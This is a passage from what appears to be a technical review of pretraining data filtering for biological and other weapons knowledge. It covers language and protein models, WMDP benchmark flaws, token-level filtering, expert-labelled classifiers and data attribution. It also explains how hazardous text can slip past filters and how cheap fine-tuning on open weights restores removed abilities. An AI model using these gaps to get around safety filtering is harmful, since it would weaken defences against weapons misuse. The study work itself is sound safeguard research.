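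A variant of circuit breaking did much less damage. It disturbs the model's internal activations during training to provoke the unwanted behaviour, then trains against that behaviour. Added to the same filtered model, it gave a robust score of 27.76%, an MMLU score of 42.08% and a HellaSwag score slightly above the unfiltered model's. Most of the damage to common sense was therefore avoidable, and a developer who watched only the score on the targeted knowledge could easily miss it.

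### A smaller effect at Anthropic

Chen and colleagues used a filter that covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and tested their filtered and unfiltered models on WMDP questions. They measured harmless knowledge with prose, computer code, mathematics and all of MMLU. They also measured performance on MMLU's chemistry and biology questions separately, because an overly aggressive filter would probably damage that knowledge first.

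For multiple-choice tests, they measured how much of a model's advantage over guessing survived:

score = (accuracy with filtering − 25%) / (accuracy without filtering − 25%)

A score of 1 means filtering changed nothing, and 0 means the filtered model does no better than guessing. At the threshold the team chose, accuracy on the WMDP questions fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. The score is therefore 5.8 / 8.7, or about 0.67, so filtering removed about a third of the model's advantage over guessing. If the ±0.4-point uncertainties on both accuracies are standard errors, the 95% interval for this reduction is about 22% to 44%.

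Chen and colleagues' unfiltered model had little knowledge to lose. It scored 33.7%, well below the 46% that always picking the longest answer gets on WMDP-Bio, although their test wasn't limited to biology. By the same formula, O'Brien and colleagues' blocklist removed 46% of their model's advantage over random guessing on the full WMDP-Bio test, where accuracy fell from 52.79% to 39.91%. The models and questions differ too much to say which filter was better.

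Chen and colleagues found no significant loss on any of the harmless tests at their chosen threshold. That is encouraging for chemistry and biology in general, but they combined the questions on those two subjects into one score. They don't say whether the score included virology, and they give no separate result for any topic close to weapons.

They also varied the threshold and plotted how much harmless knowledge the models lost with each further reduction in the WMDP score. When they filtered too aggressively, the models lost mainly chemistry and biology knowledge. A filter that used subject as a proxy for danger would produce this pattern, but so would one that detected danger imperfectly, because its mistakes would fall mostly on text that resembles dangerous text. Telling the two apart would require scores for several topics at different distances from the hazard, such as virology,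 immunology and botany.

O'Brien and colleagues followed their blocklist with a classifier that returned many documents to the corpus without raising the robust score. But when Chen and colleagues followed their classifier with a prompted judge, the filter no longer had any benefit.

The difference may have arisen because the classifier had learned from the papers behind WMDP-Bio, and so removed text from which a model could learn the answers. The judge was given only written rules about harm, and may have kept such text as harmless.

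### Removing proteins by type of virus

When a filter removes text, nobody can be sure how much of its effect comes from losing the subject matter and how much from losing the dangerous content. Protein databases avoid this problem because they record which organism each protein comes from, so a filter can remove the proteins of exactly one group of organisms, and researchers can widen or narrow that group.

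Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, applied data filtering to ESM-2, a widely used design for protein language models. A protein is a chain of amino acids, which biologists write as a string of letters. The model learns to fill in hidden letters, and scientists use what it has learned to predict a protein's structure or the effect of a mutation. The same abilities might help someone design a more dangerous pathogen.

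The team trained models of five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, on about 50 million proteins. The table shows how four filters affected the models with 650 million parameters. Loss is the cross-entropy described earlier, so a higher loss means worse predictions. Contact precision measures how well one can use the model to predict which distant parts of a protein touch when it folds. Dashes mark averages that the paper plots but doesn't give as numbers.

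| Proteins removed | Number removed | Share of corpus | Increase in loss on viral proteins | Change in contact precision on viral proteins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All viruses and close relatives of their proteins | 2,363,337 | 4.77% | 0.161 | −3.60 points |
| All viruses | 434,907 | 0.88% | 0.125 | −1.70 points |
| Virus families that infect eukaryotes (animals, plants, fungi and other organisms whose cells have a nucleus) | 130,503 | 0.26% | – | – |
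| Virus families that infect humans | 55,929 | 0.11% | 0.102 | −0.41 points |

An increase in loss of 0.161 means the probability the model assigns to the correct amino acid falls by about 15% on average. For the narrowest filter, the fall is about 10%. The widest filter removed 42 times as many proteins as the narrowest, but increased the loss by only 1.6 times as much.

In contact prediction, by contrast, the narrowest filter hardly reduced precision, while the widest reduced it about nine times as much. A developer who chose a filter by its effect on one of these tasks could misjudge its effect on the other.

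The filters did very little damage to performance on non-viral proteins. When a filter removed all viruses, whether or not it also removed their relatives, loss on these proteins stayed within 0.008 of the unfiltered model's at every model size. Contact precision on them improved slightly in the largest models trained without any viruses.

Text may be harder to separate by subject than protein sequences. A model learns little about most human proteins from the sequence of a viral protein, but a paper on a virus may also explain how the immune system works, how to run a clinical trial or how to interpret a blood test. Removing virology papers could therefore damage a model's knowledge of medicine.

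### Which viruses the models forgot

Maiwald and colleagues also measured losses within the removed subject, which neither text experiment reported. They divided 5,161 viral test proteins into five groups. One group contains proteins from pathogens on the Australia Group's export-control list or US government lists of controlled biological agents, and another contains only influenza A proteins.

The table below gives two comparisons for models with 650 million parameters. The first column of results compares removing all viruses with removing nothing. The last column gives the extra loss from removing all viruses and their relatives rather than only families that infect humans.

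| Test proteins | Number | Increase in loss from removing all viruses | Extra loss from the widest filter compared with the narrowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Viruses of bacteria, and unclassified viruses | 1,462 | 0.029 | 0.068 |
| Viruses of eukaryotes, but not of humans | 1,472 | 0.027 | 0.038 |
| Human viruses not on the lists | 1,461 | 0.361 | 0.098 |
| Listed pathogens other than influenza A | 493 | 0.070 | 0.015 |
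| Influenza A | 273 | 0.008 | 0.007 |

The listed pathogens are the closest thing in this experiment to a hazard. Removing all viruses from the training data increased the loss on these pathogens by 0.070, but the increase was five times as large on unlisted human viruses, which accounted for 82% of the total damage.

Widening the filter had an even less favourable effect, increasing the loss by only 0.015 on the listed pathogens but by 0.068 on viruses of bacteria and unclassified viruses. By this measure, removing the additional 2.3 million proteins caught by the widest filter mostly reduced knowledge that the lists don't cover.

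Most of the damage from filtering was to predictions of proteins from retroviruses, the family that includes HIV. In the 3-billion-parameter model trained without viruses, retroviruses accounted for about 77.5% of the damage among families with at least 20 test proteins. The unfiltered models had predicted retroviral proteins better than those of any other family. The loss depended heavily on how much the unfiltered model had learned, which is not necessarily related to danger.

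The small loss on influenza A may have a similar explanation. To keep the tests fair, Maiwald and colleagues removed close matches to the test proteins, and to a further 917 influenza A proteins, from every training set. The unfiltered model may therefore have learned relatively little about influenza.

These groups don't divide neatly into dangerous and harmless. HIV belongs to an unlisted group but causes a serious disease, and many proteins of a listed virus are of no special use to an attacker. The researchers also stress that their tests measure predictive ability and that nobody can yet convert a change in these scores into an estimate of biological risk.

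When the team used narrower filters that removed only viral families that infect humans, or only those that infect eukaryotes, predictions got worse mainly for the removed families. Predictions also appeared to get worse for some other families, but most of these had too few test proteins for a reliable average. The models' knowledge of a viral family apparently depended on training data from that family.

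The team didn't train a model on data that excluded only the listed pathogens, so the effect of that filter remains unknown. The results above suggest that it would leave knowledge of most other viruses intact. It might also remove less knowledge of the listed pathogens than a filter that removes whole families, because text about their unlisted relatives would stay in the training data.

### Larger models lose more, and can get it back

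Filtering had a larger effect on larger protein models. Removing all viruses from the training data increased the loss on viral proteins by 0.006 in the smallest model and 0.173 in the largest. Maiwald and colleagues also measured how well each model's ranking of mutations matched laboratory results, using a correlation that is 1 for a perfect match. Filtering made no significant difference in models with up to 150 million parameters, but it reduced the average correlation on viral proteins by 0.068 at 650 million parameters and by 0.124 at 3 billion.

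The gap grew because the unfiltered models improved more with size. From the smallest model to the largest, the filtered models improved 99% as much as the unfiltered models on mutations in non-viral proteins, but only 36% as much on those in viral proteins. The paper cites two studies that found the same trend in language models of up to 5 billion parameters trained on text.

If harmless knowledge of a filtered subject behaves the same way, tests on small models will underestimate how much a larger one would lose. A small model may have learned so little virology that filtering seems to make no difference. The evidence is still limited, since Maiwald and colleagues trained only one model for each combination of size and filter and applied neither of the two narrower filters to the largest models' training data.

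A user with access to a model's weights can restore most of the missing ability. The team trained the filtered models further on the viral proteins the filter removed, until their average performance matched that of the unfiltered models. The most expensive case took 12 to 20 hours on one high-end chip, at an estimated cost of $47 to $79. The team also estimates that one run of the 10,000-step attack on the text models of O'Brien and colleagues would cost about $50 for someone who already had suitable data and the skill to use it.

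Training on harmless data restored some of the ability. The largest protein model trained without viruses or their relatives had an average correlation of 0.141 on a set of viral mutation tests. Further training on laboratory results for non-viral proteins alone raised it to 0.214. This closed 63% of the original gap with the unfiltered model, which also improved with the same training and stayed ahead.

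Legitimate users, such as a laboratory working on vaccines, could also restore the viral knowledge they need for less than $100 if they had the model's weights and the removed proteins, most of which are in public databases. But in the 650-million-parameter models, restoring viral performance slightly increased the loss on non-viral proteins, by 0.011 to 0.026, which is more than the original filtering had.

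## Why hazardous text can pass a filter that removes the subject

A filter that removes every virology paper still leaves some dangerous text in the corpus, because some of that text is about other subjects and some is in documents that are mostly about something else. If a developer adjusts the filter to keep harmless virology, it will also keep dangerous virology unless it can distinguish the two.

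### Dangerous text in another field's words

Advice on evading a supplier's safety checks might read like ordinary writing about shipping or purchasing. A blocklist built from virology papers has few terms that would catch it. In the two-stage filter of O'Brien and colleagues, a document the blocklist misses never reaches the classifier, so a better classifier would not catch it.

Translation has much the same effect as a change of field. The classifier's training text and the main corpus were both entirely in English. A developer with a multilingual corpus would need blocklist terms and labelled examples in every language.

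Some text may also improve a model's abilities without stating any of the facts a classifier detects. Rathi and Radford (2026) discuss this problem with their filter, which removes medical text, in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*. They chose medicine as a harmless substitute because they couldn't train models large enough to show dangerous abilities. Their classifier detects medical knowledge, but they would like to remove whatever text makes a model better at medicine. The two mostly overlap, though the classifier could still give a low score to a passage with a large influence on the model.

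Evo 2, a model trained on DNA sequences, is a possible case. Its developers excluded the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, as Maiwald and colleagues mention. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (2025) tests whether Evo 2's internal activations could still help predict the virulence of influenza A viruses, or how severe a disease they cause. The researchers fitted a simple probe to 37 examples and tested it on another 332. Evo 2 did 77% better than Llama 3.1 8B, a general language model, and the researchers concluded that harmful knowledge had probably survived the filtering. But they had no unfiltered Evo 2 for comparison, so they couldn't measure how much the filtering removed.

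### Methods that matter only in combination

Suppose a task requires two pieces of knowledge, which appear in separate documents. A reader with neither piece, or only one, succeeds 1% of the time, while a reader with both succeeds 5% of the time. Each document alone then provides no uplift, but together they provide 4 percentage points.

A filter that scores one document at a time has no good way to catch two documents that are dangerous only in combination. Even a perfect judge of uplift would pass both. A topical filter removes one if it is about virology, and keeps both if they describe general laboratory or engineering methods.

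People can combine documents without a model, but a model may make it easier. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), by researchers at Amazon, lists this among the main concerns about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. Models may reduce the time, skill and judgment a non-expert needs to turn "dispersed information into a coherent plan of action".

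### Short passages in long documents

Models can learn from fragments. Rathi and Radford recall that GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, learned basic French from English documents that occasionally quoted a French phrase. A filter that removed French documents would have left those phrases in.

Rathi and Radford's medical experiment suggests how much such fragments matter. One filter removed whole documents that a classifier judged to be medical, while another removed only the medical tokens, wherever they occurred. An unfiltered model would need about a thirtieth of the training computation of their largest document-filtered model, which had 1.8 billion parameters, to predict medical text equally well. It would need less than one seven-thousandth of the training computation of the token-filtered model of the same size to match that model.

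The document classifier did well on its own test, with an F1 score of 0.94. Medical passages in documents on other subjects probably account for much of the gap. Some of it may also come from the different labels used to train the two classifiers, or from the placeholders that the token filter put into the text. Models trained with either filter scored near chance on two multiple-choice medical exams, but the one trained with document filtering gave noticeably better answers to open questions.

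A short passage's chance of escaping a filter depends on the scoring rule. Ten names from a list of sensitive terms make up 5% of a 200-word passage, but only 0.05% of a 20,000-word report that contains the passage and no other listed names. Chen and colleagues' density-based keyword filter would give that report a very low score. O'Brien and colleagues' blocklist avoids this dilution, but it passes a dangerous paragraph that contains only one listed term.

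When Rathi and Radford randomly flipped some of their classifier's labels, even a slight increase in the error rate made filtering much less effective. Hazardous documents mislabelled as safe stay in the corpus. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) proposes limiting the damage from such errors by training the model so that what it learns from labelled text goes into designated parameters, which the developer can then remove. In an experiment with stories in two languages, text in the unwanted language mostly changed those parameters even when it had no label.

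### What a higher threshold lets back in

A developer who wants to keep 90% of harmless virology can raise the threshold until the filter flags only the highest-scoring 10% of it. The amount of dangerous virology that then gets through depends on how well the filter separates dangerous from harmless virology, as measured by its AUC within that subject. The table assumes that the scores of dangerous and harmless virology papers follow bell curves of equal width.

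| AUC within virology | Harmless virology kept | Dangerous virology passed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 90% | 90% |
| 0.70 | 90% | 71% |
| 0.90 | 90% | 30% |
| 0.95 | 90% | 15% |

The first row is the purely topical filter, which can't selectively keep harmless papers. A filter with an AUC of 0.70 is hardly an improvement, though a developer might reasonably call it better than chance.

### Recall when some of the danger lies elsewhere

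Suppose a filter flags 98% of the dangerous text inside its subject and 10% of the dangerous text outside it. The first figure is the recall that O'Brien and colleagues measured for their blocklist, though on documents labelled by topic. The second is invented. If s is the share of all dangerous text that lies outside the subject, then

overall recall = 0.98 × (1 − s) + 0.10 × s

| Dangerous text outside the subject | Overall recall | Recall on a test drawn only from inside | Share of missed text that lies outside |
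|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 93.6% | 98% | 70% |
| 10% | 89.2% | 98% | 83% |
| 20% | 80.4% | 98% | 92% |
| 30% | 71.6% | 98% | 95% |

Over this range, the share of dangerous text the filter misses rises from 6.4% to 28.4%, while the test result stays the same. Even perfect recall on virology text would raise overall recall by less than two percentage points in every row.

We can't estimate s from O'Brien and colleagues' test sets, because their positive documents all came from the forget set or from web pages the blocklist had already flagged. That would require searching the rest of the corpus for dangerous text, which is slow for the reasons given in the discussion of sampling.

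### A test that rewards removing the subject

Low WMDP-Bio scores in filtered models do not settle whether hazardous text passes the filter, because O'Brien and colleagues built the filter on a forget set that includes the papers behind the test questions. The filter removed text resembling those papers, so we would expect the scores to fall whether or not any of that text was dangerous.

One hypothetical filter recognises only virology and removes all of it. Another removes every document that provides real uplift and keeps all harmless virology. A model trained on the first filter's data would fail WMDP-Bio. A model trained on the second's might score as well as an unfiltered model, because the test's questions deliberately cover harmless knowledge that stands in for hazardous knowledge. A developer who compared the filters by WMDP-Bio score would therefore choose the first.

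One public question, for example, is why mice exposed to one strain of flu are partly protected against another. The answer is a fact about immunity that a filter meant to remove dangerous uplift should probably keep.

O'Brien and colleagues write that developers need to define the boundary between acceptable and unacceptable behaviour carefully, but say they don't attempt this themselves and use WMDP-Bio as their target instead. The scores are still evidence of whether the filter removed the subject, but they can't serve as a separate check on whether the subject was the right thing to remove.

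Chen and colleagues' experiment is similarly circular, because they used WMDP questions to test both their classifiers and the trained models. A classifier that recognises the material on the test can do well at both stages.

This makes the failure of Chen and colleagues' two-step filter, in which adding a prompted judge removed the benefit, harder to interpret. They offer two explanations, that real documents differed from the synthetic test and that harm is hard to define in a prompt. Both imply that the judge cleared documents it should have removed.

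The alternative raised earlier, that the judge correctly cleared harmless papers and the model then learned the answers from them, is an inference that Chen and colleagues don't make. Their manual review counts against it, since the flagged samples contained the kind of information they wanted to remove. But they don't report how many documents they read, or whether they separately checked those the judge had cleared. Experts could settle the matter by reading a random sample of the cleared documents.

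The small rise in the WMDP score could be noise. If the ±0.4-point uncertainties on Chen and colleagues' published accuracies are standard errors and also apply here, they amount to about ±0.07 on the relative scale where 1 means no change, and the rise is well within that range.

### Questions that models could answer without reading them

WMDP-Bio is also a flawed test of its own subject. To find questions answerable from the options alone, O'Brien and colleagues gave three language models only the options. The models scored 54.67%, 51.38% and 50.12%, about twice what guessing would achieve. All three got the same 405 questions right, or 31.81% of the test. If each had guessed independently, all three would have been right on about 20 questions.

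Memorisation is unlikely to explain Llama 3.3 70B's result on the test, because the model's training data reportedly ends in December 2023, before Li and colleagues published the test in March 2024.

Filtering lowered scores on these 405 questions more than on the others. The comparison below uses the model whose data was filtered with the blocklist in the main corpus and with the two-stage filter in the final stage.

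| Questions | Unfiltered model | Filtered model | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 405 answerable from the options alone | 73.33% | 56.79% | 16.5 points |
| 868 others | 43.20% | 33.87% | 9.3 points |
| All 1,273 | 52.79% | 41.16% | 11.6 points |

The 405 questions make up less than a third of the test but account for about 45% of the fall. A model can do well on them without knowing the answers. It may still need some biology, for instance to notice that three of the options are false, so the fall on these questions doesn't prove that the filter only made the model worse at guessing. But the full test overstates how much specific knowledge the filter removed.

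### Tests closer to practical uplift

A test of practical uplift has to specify the users, what they could do without the model, the tasks, the scoring method and how large a difference matters. The Amazon framework sets out these requirements and compares the attack plans that non-experts produce using a model with those they produce using only public tools. Someone who can write a plan may still be unable to build a working weapon, but this design at least measures a difference between people with and without the model.

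Amazon already separates evidence of hazardous knowledge from evidence of uplift. *Evaluating Nova 2.0 Lite model under Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework* (2026) reports WMDP scores as a measure of "hazardous-knowledge recall". Amazon also ran uplift studies with people to judge whether the model crosses the company's threshold for CBRN weapons.

Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, describe OpenAI's practical tests of gpt-oss, a model whose weights anyone can download. OpenAI had filtered the model's pretraining data with the CBRN filters it had used for GPT-4o, and had roughly halved several biology datasets. The tests included finding mistakes in laboratory protocols, troubleshooting failed experiments and answering questions about knowledge that people normally gain by working in a lab.

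Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, another OpenAI model, which performs about as well on general tests but didn't have its biology data halved in this way. On biology, gpt-oss did about as well as its general ability would predict, although they had expected o4-mini to do better. They concluded that the reduction had little effect.

That result comes from halving the biology data, not from applying the CBRN filter. Halving still leaves plenty of biology to learn from, so the result is weak evidence about the effect of removing the subject entirely. The two models also differ in other ways, and the comparison can't separate the effects of those differences from the effect of the data.

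Some filters are too general to help answer the question. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes filtering sexual content and personal data from the training corpus of Beam, a language model, and leaves "tailored proactive detection for individual harms" to future work. A practical biology score for such a model would reveal almost nothing about hazard filters.

The missing experiment would compare a filtered and an unfiltered model that are otherwise identical and capable enough to help someone in a laboratory. O'Brien and colleagues compared models that differ only in filtering, but the models are small and were not trained as assistants, and their biological knowledge was tested only with multiple-choice questions. They note that real misuse may depend on other skills, such as interpreting images and using tools.

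A trial with people would also have to be large. If 5% of novices succeeded with the unfiltered model and 2.5% with the filtered one, researchers would need about 900 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial had 153 participants in total. Scoring plans or intermediate steps would require fewer people, because the scores would also show differences among the participants who failed, who would be the majority.

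### Dangerous text that the user supplies

A filter controls what a model learns in training, but a user or a search tool can add new text to the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models answered questions about biology abstracts well when the prompt included the abstract.

Models trained with circuit breaking did worse even when given the answer, because that method disrupts how a model processes the material.

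Finding an answer in an abstract is much easier than using a paper to plan an experiment, so the test doesn't show that the filtered models could turn a dangerous document into useful advice. Larger models might be able to, and Rathi and Radford say that capable models might learn a removed skill from a few examples supplied by a search tool.

This limit would remain even if a filter removed exactly the dangerous documents instead of using topic as a proxy. A user could find one of those documents elsewhere and paste it into the prompt, where the model could read it. A developer would have to address that by screening prompts or restricting search tools. Those measures would not restore the harmless virology that a topical filter removed, or erase dangerous advice that the model learned from documents on other subjects.

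### Whether removing the subject blocks misuse anyway

A defender of topical filters can accept most of this and still argue that dangerous work requires background knowledge. A model must understand viruses to help someone with a dangerous one. If the filter removes that understanding, a few dangerous passages left in the corpus may be of little use, just as one page of an advanced textbook is to someone who never took the introductory course.

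Rathi and Radford's results partly support this. Their filtered models could produce medical vocabulary but almost always misused it. When asked about bone cysts, one kept repeating the word "bacteria", and others gave fluent answers that were entirely false. The models had lost all ability to reason about medicine, not just a list of facts. But they were small, and a larger model could fill more of the gaps from any medical text that remained.

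The filtered models of O'Brien and colleagues also learned slowly when trained further on the forget papers, as one would expect if they lacked the background needed to learn from them. But learning was again measured with WMDP-Bio, so this is evidence about relearning the subject. Nobody tested whether the models had become less useful for causing harm.

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) concludes that filtering seems to work better on broad domains of knowledge than on narrower behaviours. This fits the argument about prerequisites only loosely. Those behaviours include producing toxic text, which needs no specialised knowledge, and a narrow set of dangerous methods is knowledge rather than a behaviour.

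Results from the protein models are some evidence against removing ever more of a subject. When Maiwald and colleagues widened their filter from human viruses to all viruses and their relatives, the models' predictions for most listed pathogens got only slightly worse. Much of the extra material apparently wasn't needed for the abilities they measured.

How much a missing prerequisite matters also depends on the user. A novice who has to learn virology from the model would lose a lot. A trained virologist already has the background and may need help only with a purchase, a piece of equipment or a general engineering method. A model trained without virology could still provide that help.

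## Narrower filters, and the case for removing a whole subject

A developer who wants a model to keep harmless virology needs a filter that can tell it apart from dangerous virology. Researchers have tried better training examples, labels from weapons experts, filters that cut individual words out of documents, and models that store a subject in parts a developer can switch off. Several of these work well in experiments, but most of the experiments removed a whole subject, such as medicine or biology, and didn't test whether the method could recognise dangerous material.

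### Harmless examples from the same subject

Matched negatives stop a classifier from succeeding just by recognizing subject or genre. *A Blind Spot in Alignment* describes a small example, a classifier called BioSafe-Guard that was trained on 300 requests to design toxins and 300 to design harmless proteins, all based on entries in the same protein database. It blocked 624 of 631 new requests for toxins and 3 of 300 for harmless proteins.

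All 600 training requests were about designing proteins, so the classifier must have learned something narrower than that subject. It may have learned to recognise toxins, but toxins are also a subject. Requests to design antidotes would be a harder test, because they have to mention toxins too. The researchers think some of the remaining errors reflect a limit that any classifier would face if it read only the text of a request.

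*SafeBench-Seq* (2025), a baseline for classifiers that screen protein sequences, compares toxins with harmless proteins chosen to have the same spread of lengths, so that a classifier can't use length as a clue. It also leaves viral proteins out of both groups. The groups could still differ in other ways, such as which organisms the proteins come from.

Among the classifiers that screen chatbot prompts, HaloGuard 1.0 went furthest in matching harmful prompts with harmless counterparts. None of the corpus filters discussed so far had a full set of such matched negatives. O'Brien and colleagues came closest with their harmless web pages, and they expect improving their filters' accuracy to be "a tractable engineering problem".

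A matched set may be expensive to build. The harmless half is easy to collect, since most virology papers are harmless. But if one in a hundred is dangerous, experts reading at random would have to label 100,000 papers to find 1,000 dangerous ones, which would cost about $5.5 million by the earlier estimate. Searching only where dangerous papers are most likely to be would cost less, but it would bring back the clustering problem.

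### Training for the worst of the four cells

Once experts have labelled each training document separately for subject and danger, the developer can sort the documents into the four cells used earlier. Ordinary training minimises the average loss over all documents, so a cell with few documents hardly matters. Another method, which researchers call group distributionally robust optimisation, minimises the average loss in whichever cell is worst:

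minimise over θ: max over k of (1 / nₖ) Σ ℓ(θ; xᵢ, yᵢ), summing over the documents i in cell k

Here θ stands for the classifier's adjustable numbers, k for a cell, nₖ for the number of documents in it, and ℓ for the loss on document xᵢ, whose correct label is yᵢ.

The table shows an invented training set of 1,000 documents. The last column gives the loss for a classifier that has learned only how common dangerous documents are inside and outside virology.

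| Cell | Documents | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous virology | 90 | 0.11 |
| Harmless virology | 10 | 2.30 |
| Dangerous text on other subjects | 10 | 4.50 |
| Harmless text on other subjects | 890 | 0.01 |

This classifier's average loss over the whole set is 0.087. A classifier that assigned every document a 10% probability of being dangerous, which is the true share, would have a loss of 0.325, so recognising virology looks like great progress in ordinary training.

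In worst-cell training, a classifier that sees only the subject does no better than one that gives every document a 50% chance of being dangerous without reading it. The subject-only classifier must give every virology document the same probability p of being dangerous, so its loss is −ln(p) on the dangerous ones and −ln(1 − p) on the harmless ones. The larger of these two losses is smallest at p = 0.5, where both are 0.693. To do better, the classifier has to find some difference between dangerous and harmless virology, though that difference could still be the wrong one, such as technical detail.

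The method gives small cells a lot of influence. When the ten harmless virology documents are the worst cell, each counts a hundred times as much as in ordinary training, and so does any labelling mistake among them. A large classifier could also memorise all 1,000 documents, which would bring the loss in every cell close to zero and leave the method nothing to correct. To prevent this, the developer would have to stop training early or use a simpler classifier.

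The closest evidence from text classification is the rebalancing experiment described earlier, which raised accuracy on a hard test. None of the hazard-filter developers discussed here reports training for the worst cell, so nobody knows how much it would help them.

### Labels from nuclear weapons experts

Neither method helps if the people labelling the documents can't recognise danger. The US National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which looks after the country's nuclear weapons, has people who can recognise nuclear danger. Anthropic worked with the NNSA and US national laboratories to build a classifier that monitors conversations with Claude rather than filtering training data.

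NNSA staff spent a year testing Claude models for dangerous nuclear knowledge in a secure environment. They then gave Anthropic a list of indicators that distinguish potentially concerning conversations about weapons development from harmless ones about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. Anthropic turned the list into a classifier.

To test the classifier, Anthropic used example prompts from the NNSA to generate hundreds of synthetic ones, some concerning and some harmless. It ran them through the classifier and sent the results to the NNSA, which checked whether the scores matched the intended labels. Anthropic then revised the classifier and repeated the cycle. Because the prompts were synthetic, the NNSA didn't have to reveal classified information and Anthropic didn't have to share its users' conversations.

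In a preliminary test on synthetic prompts, the classifier detected 94.8% of the queries about nuclear weapons and raised no false alarms. Its overall accuracy was 96.2%. Since all the errors were misses, the share of prompts that were concerning must have been about

(1 − 0.962) / (1 − 0.948) ≈ 73%

A test of 300 prompts would then have contained only about 80 harmless ones. Zero false alarms among 80 prompts is consistent with a true rate as high as 3.7%.

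In real use, the classifier raised false alarms on some conversations that mentioned nuclear weapons only because events in the Middle East had put them in the news. It apparently flagged them for their subject because the synthetic prompts hadn't covered this kind of harmless conversation. A second system, which reviews several flagged conversations together, correctly identified these as discussions of current events. The classifier also caught concerning prompts from Anthropic's own testers, who didn't know it was running.

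Of the projects discussed here, this one came closest to having experts label danger within a single subject. Its published figures don't separate easy harmless prompts from hard ones, so they don't measure how well the classifier does near the boundary. The method would also be harder to apply to a training corpus, because experts would have to judge long papers instead of short prompts, and do so in biology, where far more of the dangerous material is mixed in with ordinary medicine.

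### Filtering words instead of documents

A filter can also be narrower by removing less text at a time. Rathi and Radford filtered individual tokens, so that a document could lose its medical passages and keep the rest. In their corpus of educational web pages, only about 23% of documents contained no medical tokens. Their document filter flagged 18% of documents, but half of the tokens it discarded were not medical.

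No one had labelled tokens as medical or non-medical, so Rathi and Radford used a sparse autoencoder. This tool breaks a language model's internal activity at each token into thousands of features, only a few of which are active at once. A person can often describe what a feature responds to, such as health information in general or research on a particular drug.

Rathi and Radford took a published autoencoder with about 16,000 features, built for Google's Gemma 2 9B. One Claude model wrote a description of each feature, and another decided from the description whether the feature was medical. After discarding features with unreliable descriptions, they were left with 600 medical ones.

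They labelled a token as medical if it activated at least two of these features at four or more standard deviations above their average. Then they extended the label to neighbouring tokens that activated at least one medical feature, and repeated this until nothing changed. This second step is meant to catch the whole phrase "insert the catheter", not just the word "catheter".

Labelling the entire corpus this way would have cost too much, so Rathi and Radford trained a smaller classifier on a sample of labelled text. It combines two small language models, one that reads forwards and one that reads backwards, because the meaning of a word such as "virus" can depend on the words before and after it. Each token's score is a weighted sum of the two models' internal values. Rathi and Radford chose this simple final step, instead of retraining the models, to make the classifier less likely to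 rely on misleading correlations.

The finished classifier had an F1 score of 0.894 on a test set of web pages. A classifier built the same way on ModernBERT-Large, the model that O'Brien and colleagues used for their filter, scored 0.812.

A developer can use the token labels to mask medical tokens or to remove them. With masking, the model reads the tokens as context but doesn't learn to predict them. With removal, the developer also replaces them with a placeholder, so the model never sees them. Masking keeps sentences intact, but the model may still learn something about medical words from reading them in context.

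### What token filtering removed and kept

By the measure described earlier, token removal slowed the largest models' learning of medicine more than 7,000-fold, compared with about 30-fold for document filtering. Both methods became more effective as the models grew.

Token filtering also did less damage than document filtering to models' knowledge of biology, which Rathi and Radford wanted to keep. They trained models with 521 million parameters on data filtered at various thresholds. For the same loss of medical ability, token-filtered models predicted biology papers better than document-filtered ones. In the largest models, token filtering slightly lowered multiple-choice scores in biology and had no visible effect on scores in more distant subjects.

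Some developers may want a model that lacks dangerous knowledge to refuse dangerous questions as well. To see whether filtering makes this harder, Rathi and Radford trained their largest models to refuse medical questions and answer ordinary requests. The token-filtered model refused medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered model did, without refusing noticeably more ordinary requests. The document-filtered model refused ordinary requests almost as often as medical questions. It did somewhat better when they trained it to produce a single refusal marker instead of a sentence.

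The token-filtered models may have learned to refuse whatever looked unfamiliar. In a related test, small models with token filtering could tell medical text from other text, but they were worse than an unfiltered model at telling neurology from infectious disease. A model that had lost all of virology might have the same trouble telling dangerous virology questions from harmless ones, and refuse both.

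All these experiments targeted medicine, which is itself a subject. Rathi and Radford defined it to include virology and immunology, and they counted the virology section of MMLU among the tests a filtered model should fail, so the loss of harmless virology was intended. The 7,000-fold slowdown shows how thoroughly a fine-grained filter can remove a subject from a corpus, but it is not evidence that such a filter can recognise dangerous material.

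Token filtering could still help a developer who had good labels for danger, because it could remove one dangerous passage from a long review and keep the rest. The labels might not have to be for individual tokens. Token classifiers did only slightly worse when Rathi and Radford trained them on labels for whole sentences or documents, so experts could label passages, which is much easier than labelling words. The filter would still miss passages that are dangerous only in combination.

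### Choosing text by its effect on the model

Rathi and Radford suggest using data attribution to find the text that actually improves an unwanted ability. Data attribution estimates how much each piece of training data contributed to something a model does.

Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) tried this on a small scale in *Bergson*. They further trained one of O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models on 130 million tokens, mostly from the WMDP forget papers. They used a method called MAGIC to trace the model's performance on the robust WMDP-Bio questions back through every step of this training to individual tokens. They then retrained the model without the 10% of tokens that had helped most, and its loss on the questions rose by 0.062. Removing a random 10% raised it by only 0.003.

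A filter like this can work without classifying texts by subject, but it requires a test of the ability that the developer wants to remove. WMDP-Bio tests knowledge that stands in for that ability, so the method will pick out tokens that teach harmless facts if those facts are on the test. With a good test of practical uplift, the same method might find the text that provides it. The experiment also didn't show how much harmless knowledge the model lost along with the 10%.

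The compute MAGIC needs is another obstacle, because the method has to follow the whole course of training. Here that was a short additional run, not pretraining. Quirke and colleagues also compared four attribution methods with the results of retraining a small model 400 times. MAGIC's predictions had a correlation of 0.98 with those results, while the three methods that need less compute had correlations between 0.18 and 0.39.

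### Storing a subject in removable parts

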